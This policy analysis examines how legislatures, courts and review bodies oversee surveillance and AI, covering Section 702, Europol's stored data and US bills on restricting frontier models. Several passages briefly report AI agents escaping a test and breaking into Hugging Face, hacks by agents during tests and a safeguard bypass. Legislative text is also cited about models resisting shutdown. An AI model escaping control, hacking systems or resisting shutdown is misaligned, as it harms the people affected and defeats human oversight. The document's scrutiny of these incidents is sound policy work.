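Congress has more leverage when it can let a surveillance power expire than when it can only make a request. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, after the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218. Nearly all Democrats and 19 Republicans voted against it. Many of the Democrats did so because Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no intelligence experience, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Trump then nominated Jay Clayton to the post, so the threat of expiry gave legislators some influence over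 who ran the agencies.

The lapse of Section 702 did not stop the surveillance. The law lets collection continue until the court's yearly approval expires, which the Brennan Center calculates will be on 17 March 2027. Companies must still comply or risk fines of $250,000 a day, according to WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Clayton himself testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in the number of communications collected. Congress wrote the law to allow this continued collection, so the agencies were not bypassing it. But an expiry date is a weak way to force a correction if collection can continue for another nine months.

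In November the intelligence director, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law by 9 December. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) criticised this plan because the incoming Democratic majority would be more likely to reform the programme. As of 18 November, legislators had not decided whether to include it in the bill. Wyden wanted a warrant rule first, and *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) quotes him as saying he had never felt so close to real reform. The top Democrats on the two intelligence committees, who were among the people best placed to know about the abuses, wanted to renew the law before the new Congress met.

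### Reviews in Canada, the Netherlands and Britain

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency can examine any federal department's security work, so it avoids the gaps in coverage that separate watchdogs leave. By early 2026 it had begun a review of how security agencies define, use and govern AI. In an earlier review, it examined how border officials choose air passengers for closer checks, partly with software that compares travel details against preset scenarios. It found that the officials could not always justify the indicators they relied on, which created a risk of discrimination, and that poor records made their decisions hard to verify.

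The review agency had what it needed to find this problem, including the scenarios. But it could only recommend better records and better evidence for the indicators, and the border agency could lawfully keep using a scenario while it decided how to respond.

The Dutch case shows the difference a binding power makes. The Dutch services had obtained bulk datasets, collections of records mostly about people of no interest to them. They had a year and a half to judge which data were relevant and were supposed to delete the rest. To keep five sets, they declared each one relevant as a whole. The review committee, the CTIVD, criticised this practice in 2020, but ministers disagreed and the services kept the data. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom then filed a complaint, and the committee's decisions on complaints are binding. In June 2022 the committee ordered the services to delete all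 five sets, which held data on millions of people.

The same overseer had thus examined much the same facts twice, and obtained deletion only when its conclusion was binding. The order concerned data rather than AI, but a service would train or run an AI model on bulk datasets like these. Dutch law also forbids the services to act against a person solely because of an automated analysis, and the committee can check compliance by looking directly in their systems. Since July 2024, a temporary law has loosened the limits on keeping bulk datasets by letting ministers renew their retention, but it has also strengthened the committee by giving it binding powers over some cyber operations.

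In Britain, a minister and then a judicial commissioner must approve the most intrusive warrants. This "double lock" is a stronger check beforehand than the American court's yearly review, but the commissioner still depends on what the applicant discloses. MI5, the domestic security service, stored intercepted material in a system without proper controls on copying and deletion. It knew of serious problems for years before it told the Investigatory Powers Commissioner in early 2019. Meanwhile, commissioners approved warrants on the assumption that MI5 was following the rules. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner then demanded improvements and inspected them, so the oversight worked once he knew of the problems. But a tribunal ruled in January 2023 that MI5 had acted unlawfully from late 2014, more than four years before it told him.

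Parliament has since eased the rules on some of the data that Britain's agencies use, after the agencies argued that the older safeguards made it hard to train machine-learning models. A 2024 law created a lighter procedure for bulk datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Once a judicial commissioner approves a category of such data, an agency can add individual datasets to it without further approval. Parliament made this change openly and for future cases, rather than letting agencies bypass the rules, but it leaves the commissioner less involved in each decision.

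Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can examine the agencies' policies and spending, and therefore their AI purchases. It can't normally investigate ongoing operations, and ministers may withhold material. The committee has also complained that its staff belong to the Cabinet Office, part of the government it is supposed to oversee.

### Europol's stored data

Europol, the EU's police agency, analyses data that national police forces send it. Under its 2016 regulation it could process data only on listed groups of people, such as suspects, convicted criminals, witnesses, victims and their contacts. By the late 2010s police were sending the full contents of seized phones and servers. A suspect's phone may hold thousands of names, and nobody can tell which belong to people in a listed group until someone sorts them.

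The European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent official who oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, opened an inquiry into Europol in 2019. In September 2020 he reprimanded the agency for keeping large amounts of unsorted data and asked it to fix the problem. Europol took some measures but set no clear limit on how long it could keep the data. The Guardian later put the amount at four petabytes or more, equivalent to millions of compact discs.

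On 3 January 2022 the supervisor used his strongest power and gave Europol six months to sort each new dataset, after which it had to delete any data it could not link to a listed group. Europol had a year to comply for data it already held. The supervisor had access, skill, independence and the power to correct, and he used all four even though Europol objected.

Europol and its supporters made the serious argument that investigators may need years to work through an encrypted network used by thousands of criminals, and that a name that seems irrelevant at first may turn out months later to be a gunman's. Small national forces often can't do this analysis themselves. The European Commission had already proposed wider powers for Europol in December 2020, so the new law was not simply a reaction to the deletion order.

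The amended regulation took effect on 28 June 2022, about six months before the deadline for deleting the old data. Europol now has 18 months to sort a new dataset, and up to three years in justified cases. Lawmakers also added two transitional clauses, Articles 74a and 74b, that let Europol keep and process data it had received before the change, subject to conditions such as a member state's request for support in an investigation. Data the supervisor had found unlawful to keep could therefore become lawful to keep before Europol had to delete it.

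The supervisor asked the EU's General Court to annul the two clauses. He argued that lawmakers had retroactively overridden his order and threatened his independence, because an agency that dislikes an order could in future wait for the legislature to cancel it. In September 2023 the court dismissed the case as inadmissible because the clauses did not directly concern him in the sense the EU treaties require. It did not decide whether the clauses were lawful, and he appealed.

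The case involved two kinds of bypass. According to the supervisor's findings, Europol broke a rule by keeping the unsorted data. Lawmakers then changed the rule retroactively. The longer limits for future data were ordinary legislation, and elected representatives passed the whole text in public, which gives it a legitimacy that a secret exception would lack. But the transitional clauses protected past conduct from a decision already made, and the only body that had tried to enforce that decision had no standing to challenge the clauses.

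The case matters for machine learning because unsorted messages are useful training data. In 2021 the supervisor had reviewed Europol's plan to develop machine-learning tools for its analysts and asked it to assess the risks of bias and error. The amended regulation now allows Europol to use personal data in research projects that train and test algorithms, under safeguards that include informing the supervisor beforehand. Timing matters more than it does for an ordinary database, because a model keeps whatever it learned about the people in a dataset even after Europol deletes the dataset. A deletion order issued after training therefore has to cover the model too, and the overseer has to know that the model exists.

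### What AI makes harder

The Canadian reviewers could ask border officials to justify each indicator because people had written the scenarios. A neural network ranks passengers using millions or billions of numerical weights instead of a written list of indicators, and even its developer may be unable to say why one traveller scored higher than another. Officials who cannot give a reason are therefore not necessarily hiding one, which makes it harder for reviewers to tell a bad decision from a good one that no one can explain.

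Supplier secrecy splits the evidence between the company, which knows how it trained the model, and the agency, which knows what its staff asked and what they did with the answers. The litigation over Claude established that the supplier may be unable to see how the armed forces use its product. An overseer's right to inspect an agency does not automatically extend to the company's files. American inspectors general can subpoena those files, but the privacy board has to ask the Attorney General to do so.

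Scale is the hardest problem. In April 2026 the House passed a bill that would have required the intelligence director's office to review every FBI search for an American each month, but the Senate declined to take it up. At the 2025 rate, that would be about 618 searches a month, which one person working full time could check if each took 15 minutes. But if an analyst asked a model to read 200,000 messages and pick out anyone who seems to be planning travel to a war zone, that would be one search under one counting rule and 200,000 under another. The same ambiguity had already arisen with the filtering tool, which involved no AI.

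Reviewers would have to work from samples. If a model reads ten million messages a year and wrongly flags one in 1,000, it makes about 10,000 mistakes, and a random sample of 3,000 messages will contain around three of them. Mistakes found this way can justify an order to repair or withdraw the model, but sampling can't identify most of the people affected. A judge hearing individual cases won't identify them either, because few will ever learn that a model flagged them.

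Overseers can partly overcome the opacity of these systems by testing the agency's own copy. For example, they could run pairs of invented travel records that differ only in the passenger's religion and see whether the scores change. They can do this without the supplier's secrets or an explanation from the model, but they need direct access to the system and staff who can design the test. The Dutch committee has both, while the American surveillance court, which works mainly from the government's filings, does not.

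## Proposals for accountability, tested on the cases

The Dutch review committee can inspect secret systems directly and, in some cases, give binding orders. Most American overseers can do neither. Congress could grant them both powers, but the President could veto a law that restrains him, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Democrats will control both chambers from 3 January 2027. By 12 November they had won at least 255 seats in the House and, with allied independents, at least 55 in the Senate, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need up to 35 House Republicans and up to 12 Senate Republicans.

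### The bills before Congress

| Bill | Main provisions on AI | Last known position | Whom it strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Emergency orders against dangerous models; licensed private auditors | In committee since July | Civilian bodies, mainly the Commerce Department |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Compulsory ability to shut a model down; emergency orders after an incident | Introduced in July | Civilian bodies, mainly Homeland Security |
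| House intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 | Legal basis for the NSA's AI Security Center; stronger inspector general | Through committee in July | Both |
| Annual defence bill for fiscal 2027 | A possible vehicle for limits on military AI | Under negotiation in November | Depends on the final text |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety duties for developers; outside testing | Outline published in November | Civilian bodies and outside researchers |

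Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). One of them, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Early that month, the bill was still pending in committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). If both chambers have not passed it by 3 January, it lapses and must be reintroduced.

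The defence bill has better prospects, because Congress passes one every year. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version by mid-October. In mid-November negotiators still had to combine the two versions. *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026) names total spending and possible military action against Iran as the hardest points, so AI may get little of the negotiators' time.

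### An evaluator whose role is fixed by law

The Atlantic Council wants a written finding from CAISI before any restriction. The finding would have to show broad, ongoing harm and reach the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within 48 hours. The restriction would end after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. If the Commerce Department acted without a finding, a company could go to court on that ground, which would be much simpler than arguing over whether a chatbot's answer is an export.

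However, the plan depends on who signs the finding. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) is one attempt to give CAISI a basis in law, and House members put its text into their draft Great American AI Act. Under that draft, the Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A Secretary who wanted to restrict a model could therefore choose the official who had to agree to it.

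Rasser's article in the national security magazine War on the Rocks, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), proposes an independent review agency with CAISI as its technical core. The agency's leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms, and Congress would protect its budget. The fixed terms may offer little protection, since the Supreme Court has held that Presidents can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. His requirement that findings be written and unclassified is more durable, because it binds whoever holds the post.

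The main risk is capture by industry. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint would displace state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists the same three laws as examples of what federal law would displace. This overlap gives critics a reason to ask whether OpenAI influenced the bill, but it doesn't prove that it did.

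Rasser replies that the existing system is already open to capture. The June shutdown began when Amazon's chief executive privately told the Treasury Secretary what his researchers had found, and nobody independent had to check the claim before the government acted on it. Rasser would fund the agency from taxes instead of industry fees and let several approved evaluators compete. He cites an estimate of $84 million a year for a properly equipped CAISI, which has received about $30 million in total since 2024.

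### Summaries, audits and a stronger inspector general

Hickok's objections to Executive Order 14409 suggest a modest reform. The NSA would give Congress an unclassified summary of each decision on a covered frontier model, and the GAO would regularly audit the secret records behind these decisions. The NSA could still test in secret, but someone outside the executive branch would check whether it treated similar models alike.

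An agency could still refuse to cooperate. The GAO can sue for records, but not for records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Congress would have to exempt model testing from that limit or withhold money until the agency admitted the auditors. Auditors with clearances can work inside the NSA's buildings, and a summary can leave out the tasks and the exploits. Both measures address the usual objection that more readers mean more leaks.

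The FRONTIER Act would require something similar only when the government restricts a model. The Commerce Secretary would send the order to four congressional committees within three days, unclassified as far as practicable, and report twice a year on the use of the power. The GAO's yearly report would cover only the market for private auditors. These provisions would not open the NSA's decisions to review.

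Those private auditors would work for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the auditors. Auditors who depend on a few clients may be lenient with them, and the bill would also protect auditors from nearly all lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. The sponsors respond that the Under Secretary must revoke the licence of an auditor whose verified models turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had warned of the problem and the developer ignored it.

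Employees might notice problems before any auditor does. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, objects that its sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections in the earlier draft. Staff could report an incident to the Under Secretary in confidence, but the bill would not stop their employer from firing them for it.

The House intelligence bill would strengthen a different watchdog, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies. He would get the law enforcement powers that inspectors general at cabinet departments already have, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). Christopher Fox, who holds the post, argued that such powers "could have served as the missing institutional safeguard" during earlier intelligence abuses. The powers might help him investigate how the NSA tests and uses models. But he does not oversee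 the Commerce Department or the White House staff, and the President could still dismiss him.

The same bill, which the House Intelligence Committee passed on 20 July, would also "codify and expand" the role of the NSA's AI Security Center, according to the committee's summary (2026). It would pay for wider use of frontier models in intelligence work and create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies. The Senate committee approved its own version in May by 14 votes to 3 (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). If Congress enacts the House's clause but does not write CAISI into law, the NSA's testers will have a basis in statute that the civilian testers lack.

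### A temporary power to restrict a model

The Center for American Progress accepts that a President may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants Congress to make any such restriction subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override, whichever law the government uses. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the most detailed version of this power to restrict models.

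Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The danger must be present or impending, and the model must be likely to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon, certain attacks or crimes without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, then a final order based on a written finding.

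Suppose that Lutnick had used this power against Anthropic on 12 June instead of export controls.

| Date | What would have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The provisional order takes effect, with written reasons if Lutnick gave no warning |
| 15 June | Deadline for sending the order to Congress |
| 22 June | Deadline for Anthropic to ask for a hearing |
| 12 July | Deadline for Lutnick's decision, if Anthropic had asked at once |
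| 19 July | The provisional order ends, if he decided on 12 July and issued no final order |
| 27 July | The latest date on which a provisional order could end |

At the hearing, Lutnick would have had to show Anthropic the information he relied on and prove that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would have lasted 90 days, and he could have renewed it only by making a new finding. These requirements are an improvement on a private letter with no end date.

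But the actual shutdown ended on 30 June, well within the provisional period, and the bill normally bars courts from blocking a provisional order. It makes an exception for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional, but the exception does not seem to cover a claim that a particular order punished a company for its speech. Judge Lin blocked the supply-chain-risk designation 23 days after Hegseth signed it, and a company facing a provisional order could not count on similar relief. If the order lapsed and no final order followed, a judge might never examine it.

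The bill's most important restraint is its exclusivity clause, which would make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Courts could not enforce any other action taken on that ground, and the developer could sue to stop it. But the clause would probably not prevent Lutnick from using export controls as he did in June, when he cited a different risk, that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. To close this gap, Congress would have to extend the clause to any restriction on general access to a model, whatever reason officials give.

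The clause would not help much against informal pressure either. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 because the government asked, so a judge would have had no order to strike down.

A new power over releases could become another means of punishing critics. The best reply is that the Commerce Department already claims a broader power with fewer conditions, so a narrow law would reduce the danger. But this holds only if the law's exclusivity clause is effective, because otherwise Congress would add a new power and leave the old one in place.

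A congressional override would be a limited check, because under the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha*, Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a measure that the President can veto. Congress would have more control if each order expired after a fixed period unless both chambers voted to extend it. But a dangerous model could then return to the market because legislators were in recess or could not agree.

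The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) deals with incidents that have already happened. Developers that earn at least $500 million a year from the most expensive models would have to keep the ability to cut off users or shut a model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, could order them to do so after a "covered incident", such as a model resisting a lawful shutdown, escaping control, or doing something unintended that kills ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

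The company would have 48 hours to ask him to reconsider, and the request would fail if he did not answer within five days. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, so judges would get involved earlier than under the FRONTIER Act. But the bill sets no expiry date for the order and no deadline for the report to Congress. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the government had no power to act. A judge might answer that a test stops being controlled once the agents get out.

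### Remedies short of a shutdown

In June the government had no formal step between asking Anthropic to act and imposing a worldwide licence requirement. Rasser proposes matching the response to the danger. If a jailbreak was narrow, the government would order the developer to fix it and monitor use. If a model gave moderate help to criminals, its developer might have to limit access and keep better logs. The government would reserve temporary restrictions for dangerous capabilities whose safeguards people can bypass, and emergency orders for acute threats to national security.

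Rasser would give the agency 72 hours for an emergency review. This is too short to evaluate a model from scratch, but the agency would only have to check one specific claim against results it already held from pre-release testing. A temporary order could follow, with an independent check and a written determination due within 30 days. If the agency missed a deadline, the order would lapse.

This mechanism fits the Fable case well. Even by the government's account, the immediate problem was a bypass that Anthropic could fix, and the company did train a new filter. An order to build the filter while the model stayed available would have tested whether Anthropic was refusing a reasonable request or officials were making an excessive one. It would have helped less if officials were really worried about a customer with ties to China, because the natural remedy then was to suspend that customer.

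A drawback of mild remedies is that officials who would hesitate to shut down a model may demand small changes all the time. Rasser answers that companies can plan for a predictable review, whereas the June shutdown cut off every customer at once. It also matters whether the law requires officials to choose the mildest adequate step. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives would require Homeland Security to respond proportionately. The FRONTIER Act would allow the Commerce Secretary to limit an order to certain users or purposes, but would not require him to do so.

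### Outside reviewers with security clearances

The Federation of American Scientists wants outsiders to check the NSA's work without making the tests public. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors of the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure buildings and staff experienced in cybersecurity. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access.

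The centres' agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so they do not rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. But many depend on the Pentagon, so they would be better placed to catch a badly designed test than to contradict their sponsor in a dispute like the one over Claude. Congress could reduce that problem by choosing the reviewers itself, or by requiring the Pentagon to send the reviewers' dissents to the intelligence committees.

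Another layer of review also adds time and cost. The Federation considers the cost manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist. To fit a 30-day window, though, the reviewers would have to approve the test method in advance and recheck only close or disputed results.

### Limits on weapons and domestic surveillance

The mechanisms discussed so far all concern how officials evaluate or restrict models, not what the armed forces and intelligence agencies may do with those models. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk even excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government."

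Congress could use its control of money to set limits. For example, it could bar the Pentagon from fielding weapons that select and attack people without human approval of each target, and bar agencies from running models over bulk records of Americans without a warrant. Before buying such a system, an agency would certify to the relevant committees how it complied. Inspectors general would check the certificates, and officials who spent money in defiance of the ban would break federal law.

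This is the only proposal that addresses the original dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. If a statute had already prohibited the two uses Anthropic objected to, "all lawful uses" would have excluded them, and the company could probably have signed. Such a law would also have met the America First Policy Institute's demand that accountable officials, not a vendor, decide how to conduct a war.

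Commanders may object that a fixed rule could get people killed when drones attack faster than people can respond. Congress could exempt defensive systems, such as those protecting a ship from missiles, and allow an emergency waiver that expires within days unless the Defense Secretary explains it to the committees. Secret interpretation of the law is a harder problem. An agency's lawyers might decide that a person who approves a list of targets has approved each one, and nobody outside the agency would know. A President could also sign the law while reserving his powers as commander-in-chief, as George W. Bush did with the limits on interrogation.

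### What would have changed in 2026

| Mechanism | June export-control directive | Halt to CAISI's reports | Supply-chain-risk designation | What an unwilling executive could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI as lead evaluator by law | Commerce would have needed a written CAISI finding | Officials would have had to break the law, if Congress had made publication a duty | No change | Replace the director, move the staff or classify the findings |
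| Unclassified summaries and GAO audit | Customers would have learned the general reason | Auditors would have asked who ordered the halt and why | Auditors could have found the mistake about remote access, though only afterwards | Write vague summaries and withhold intelligence records |
| Temporary power with disclosure and court review | Commerce would have had to claim an imminent catastrophe and tell Congress within three days | No change | No change | Name another danger and use export controls, or ask informally |
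| Graduated remedies | Anthropic would have repaired the bypass while Fable stayed available | No change | The Pentagon would have had to try ending the contract first, if the rule covered procurement | Declare every milder step inadequate |
| Cleared outside reviewers | Experts would have checked Amazon's claim before the shutdown | A second group would have seen any classified results, but not published them | Experts could have checked whether Anthropic was able to switch Claude off | Ignore the advice or pick friendly reviewers |
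| Limits on weapons and surveillance | No change | No change | Anthropic would have had little reason to insist on its two restrictions | Interpret the limits narrowly in secret |

The entry on CAISI and the June directive depends on Anthropic's account, in which CAISI's researchers considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, they might have refused to sign a finding of broad harm. If they privately thought otherwise, the shutdown would still have gone ahead, with a signed finding to support it.

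The designation shows the limits of requiring written findings. The narrower procurement law required Hegseth to consider milder measures, but he went ahead without discussing any, which gave Judge Lin a clear ground for ruling against him in August. Under the broader law, the appeals court in Washington accepted his wish for a clean break. A duty to give reasons therefore depends mainly on judges' willingness to enforce it. For future designations, the most direct remedy would be for Congress to define "manipulate" as covert or deceptive conduct, much as Judge Henderson read it.

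The halt to CAISI's reports is the hardest of the three to prevent, because officials could impose it with an instruction that no outsider saw. If the law required CAISI to publish a summary within, say, 90 days of each evaluation, anyone could notice when one was missing. Congress could also let members of the public sue for a missing summary, as they can for records under the Freedom of Information Act. Officials could still reduce the number of evaluations or classify their results, so the deadline would work best with an audit.

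The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish redacted audit reports themselves, which would be harder for the White House to stop. But these reports would not replace CAISI's work on DeepSeek or Kimi, since Chinese companies have little reason to hire American auditors.

### What House Democrats plan

On 2 December the House Oversight Committee held a hearing on hacks AI agents had carried out during tests. Democrats promised investigations and new rules for AI companies once they take control in January, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). Representative Maxwell Frost said companies whose models can carry out such breaches must also secure the systems they run.

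Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah and two Democrats published the outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. Developers would have to publish and follow safety frameworks, disclose how they use AI for autonomous research, and set up channels for working with the government and outside researchers. They would face civil penalties for violations. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for further requirements, including compulsory tests for dangerous cyber skills before release.

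Republicans at the hearing wanted to use existing law first. Eric Burlison pointed to statutes on hacking, fraud and theft, and doubted that rules taking two or three years to write could keep up with the technology. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued that people had designed the faulty tests and that the law can hold them responsible. But the main federal hacking law is a poor fit because it requires intent, and in many of these cases no human had asked the agent to break in.

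These plans mostly target companies. None of the duties in the outline would have stopped Lutnick's letter, the instruction to CAISI or Hegseth's designation. Outside researchers with access to models could at least publish some findings if the government again told its own testers to stop.

The promised investigations could also reach officials, and they don't require the president's signature. Legal 500 reports that Democrats have pledged close oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracting decisions since 2025, which would cover the designation. From January, committee chairs can subpoena the evaluation that Kessler mentioned, the unpublished framework and any written instruction to CAISI. In 2026 Khanna and the five senators could only ask for answers. The administration can resist a subpoena in court for years, so the committees could act faster by threatening the budget of the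 office that is withholding the records, as Congress did for the Commerce Department's inspector general.
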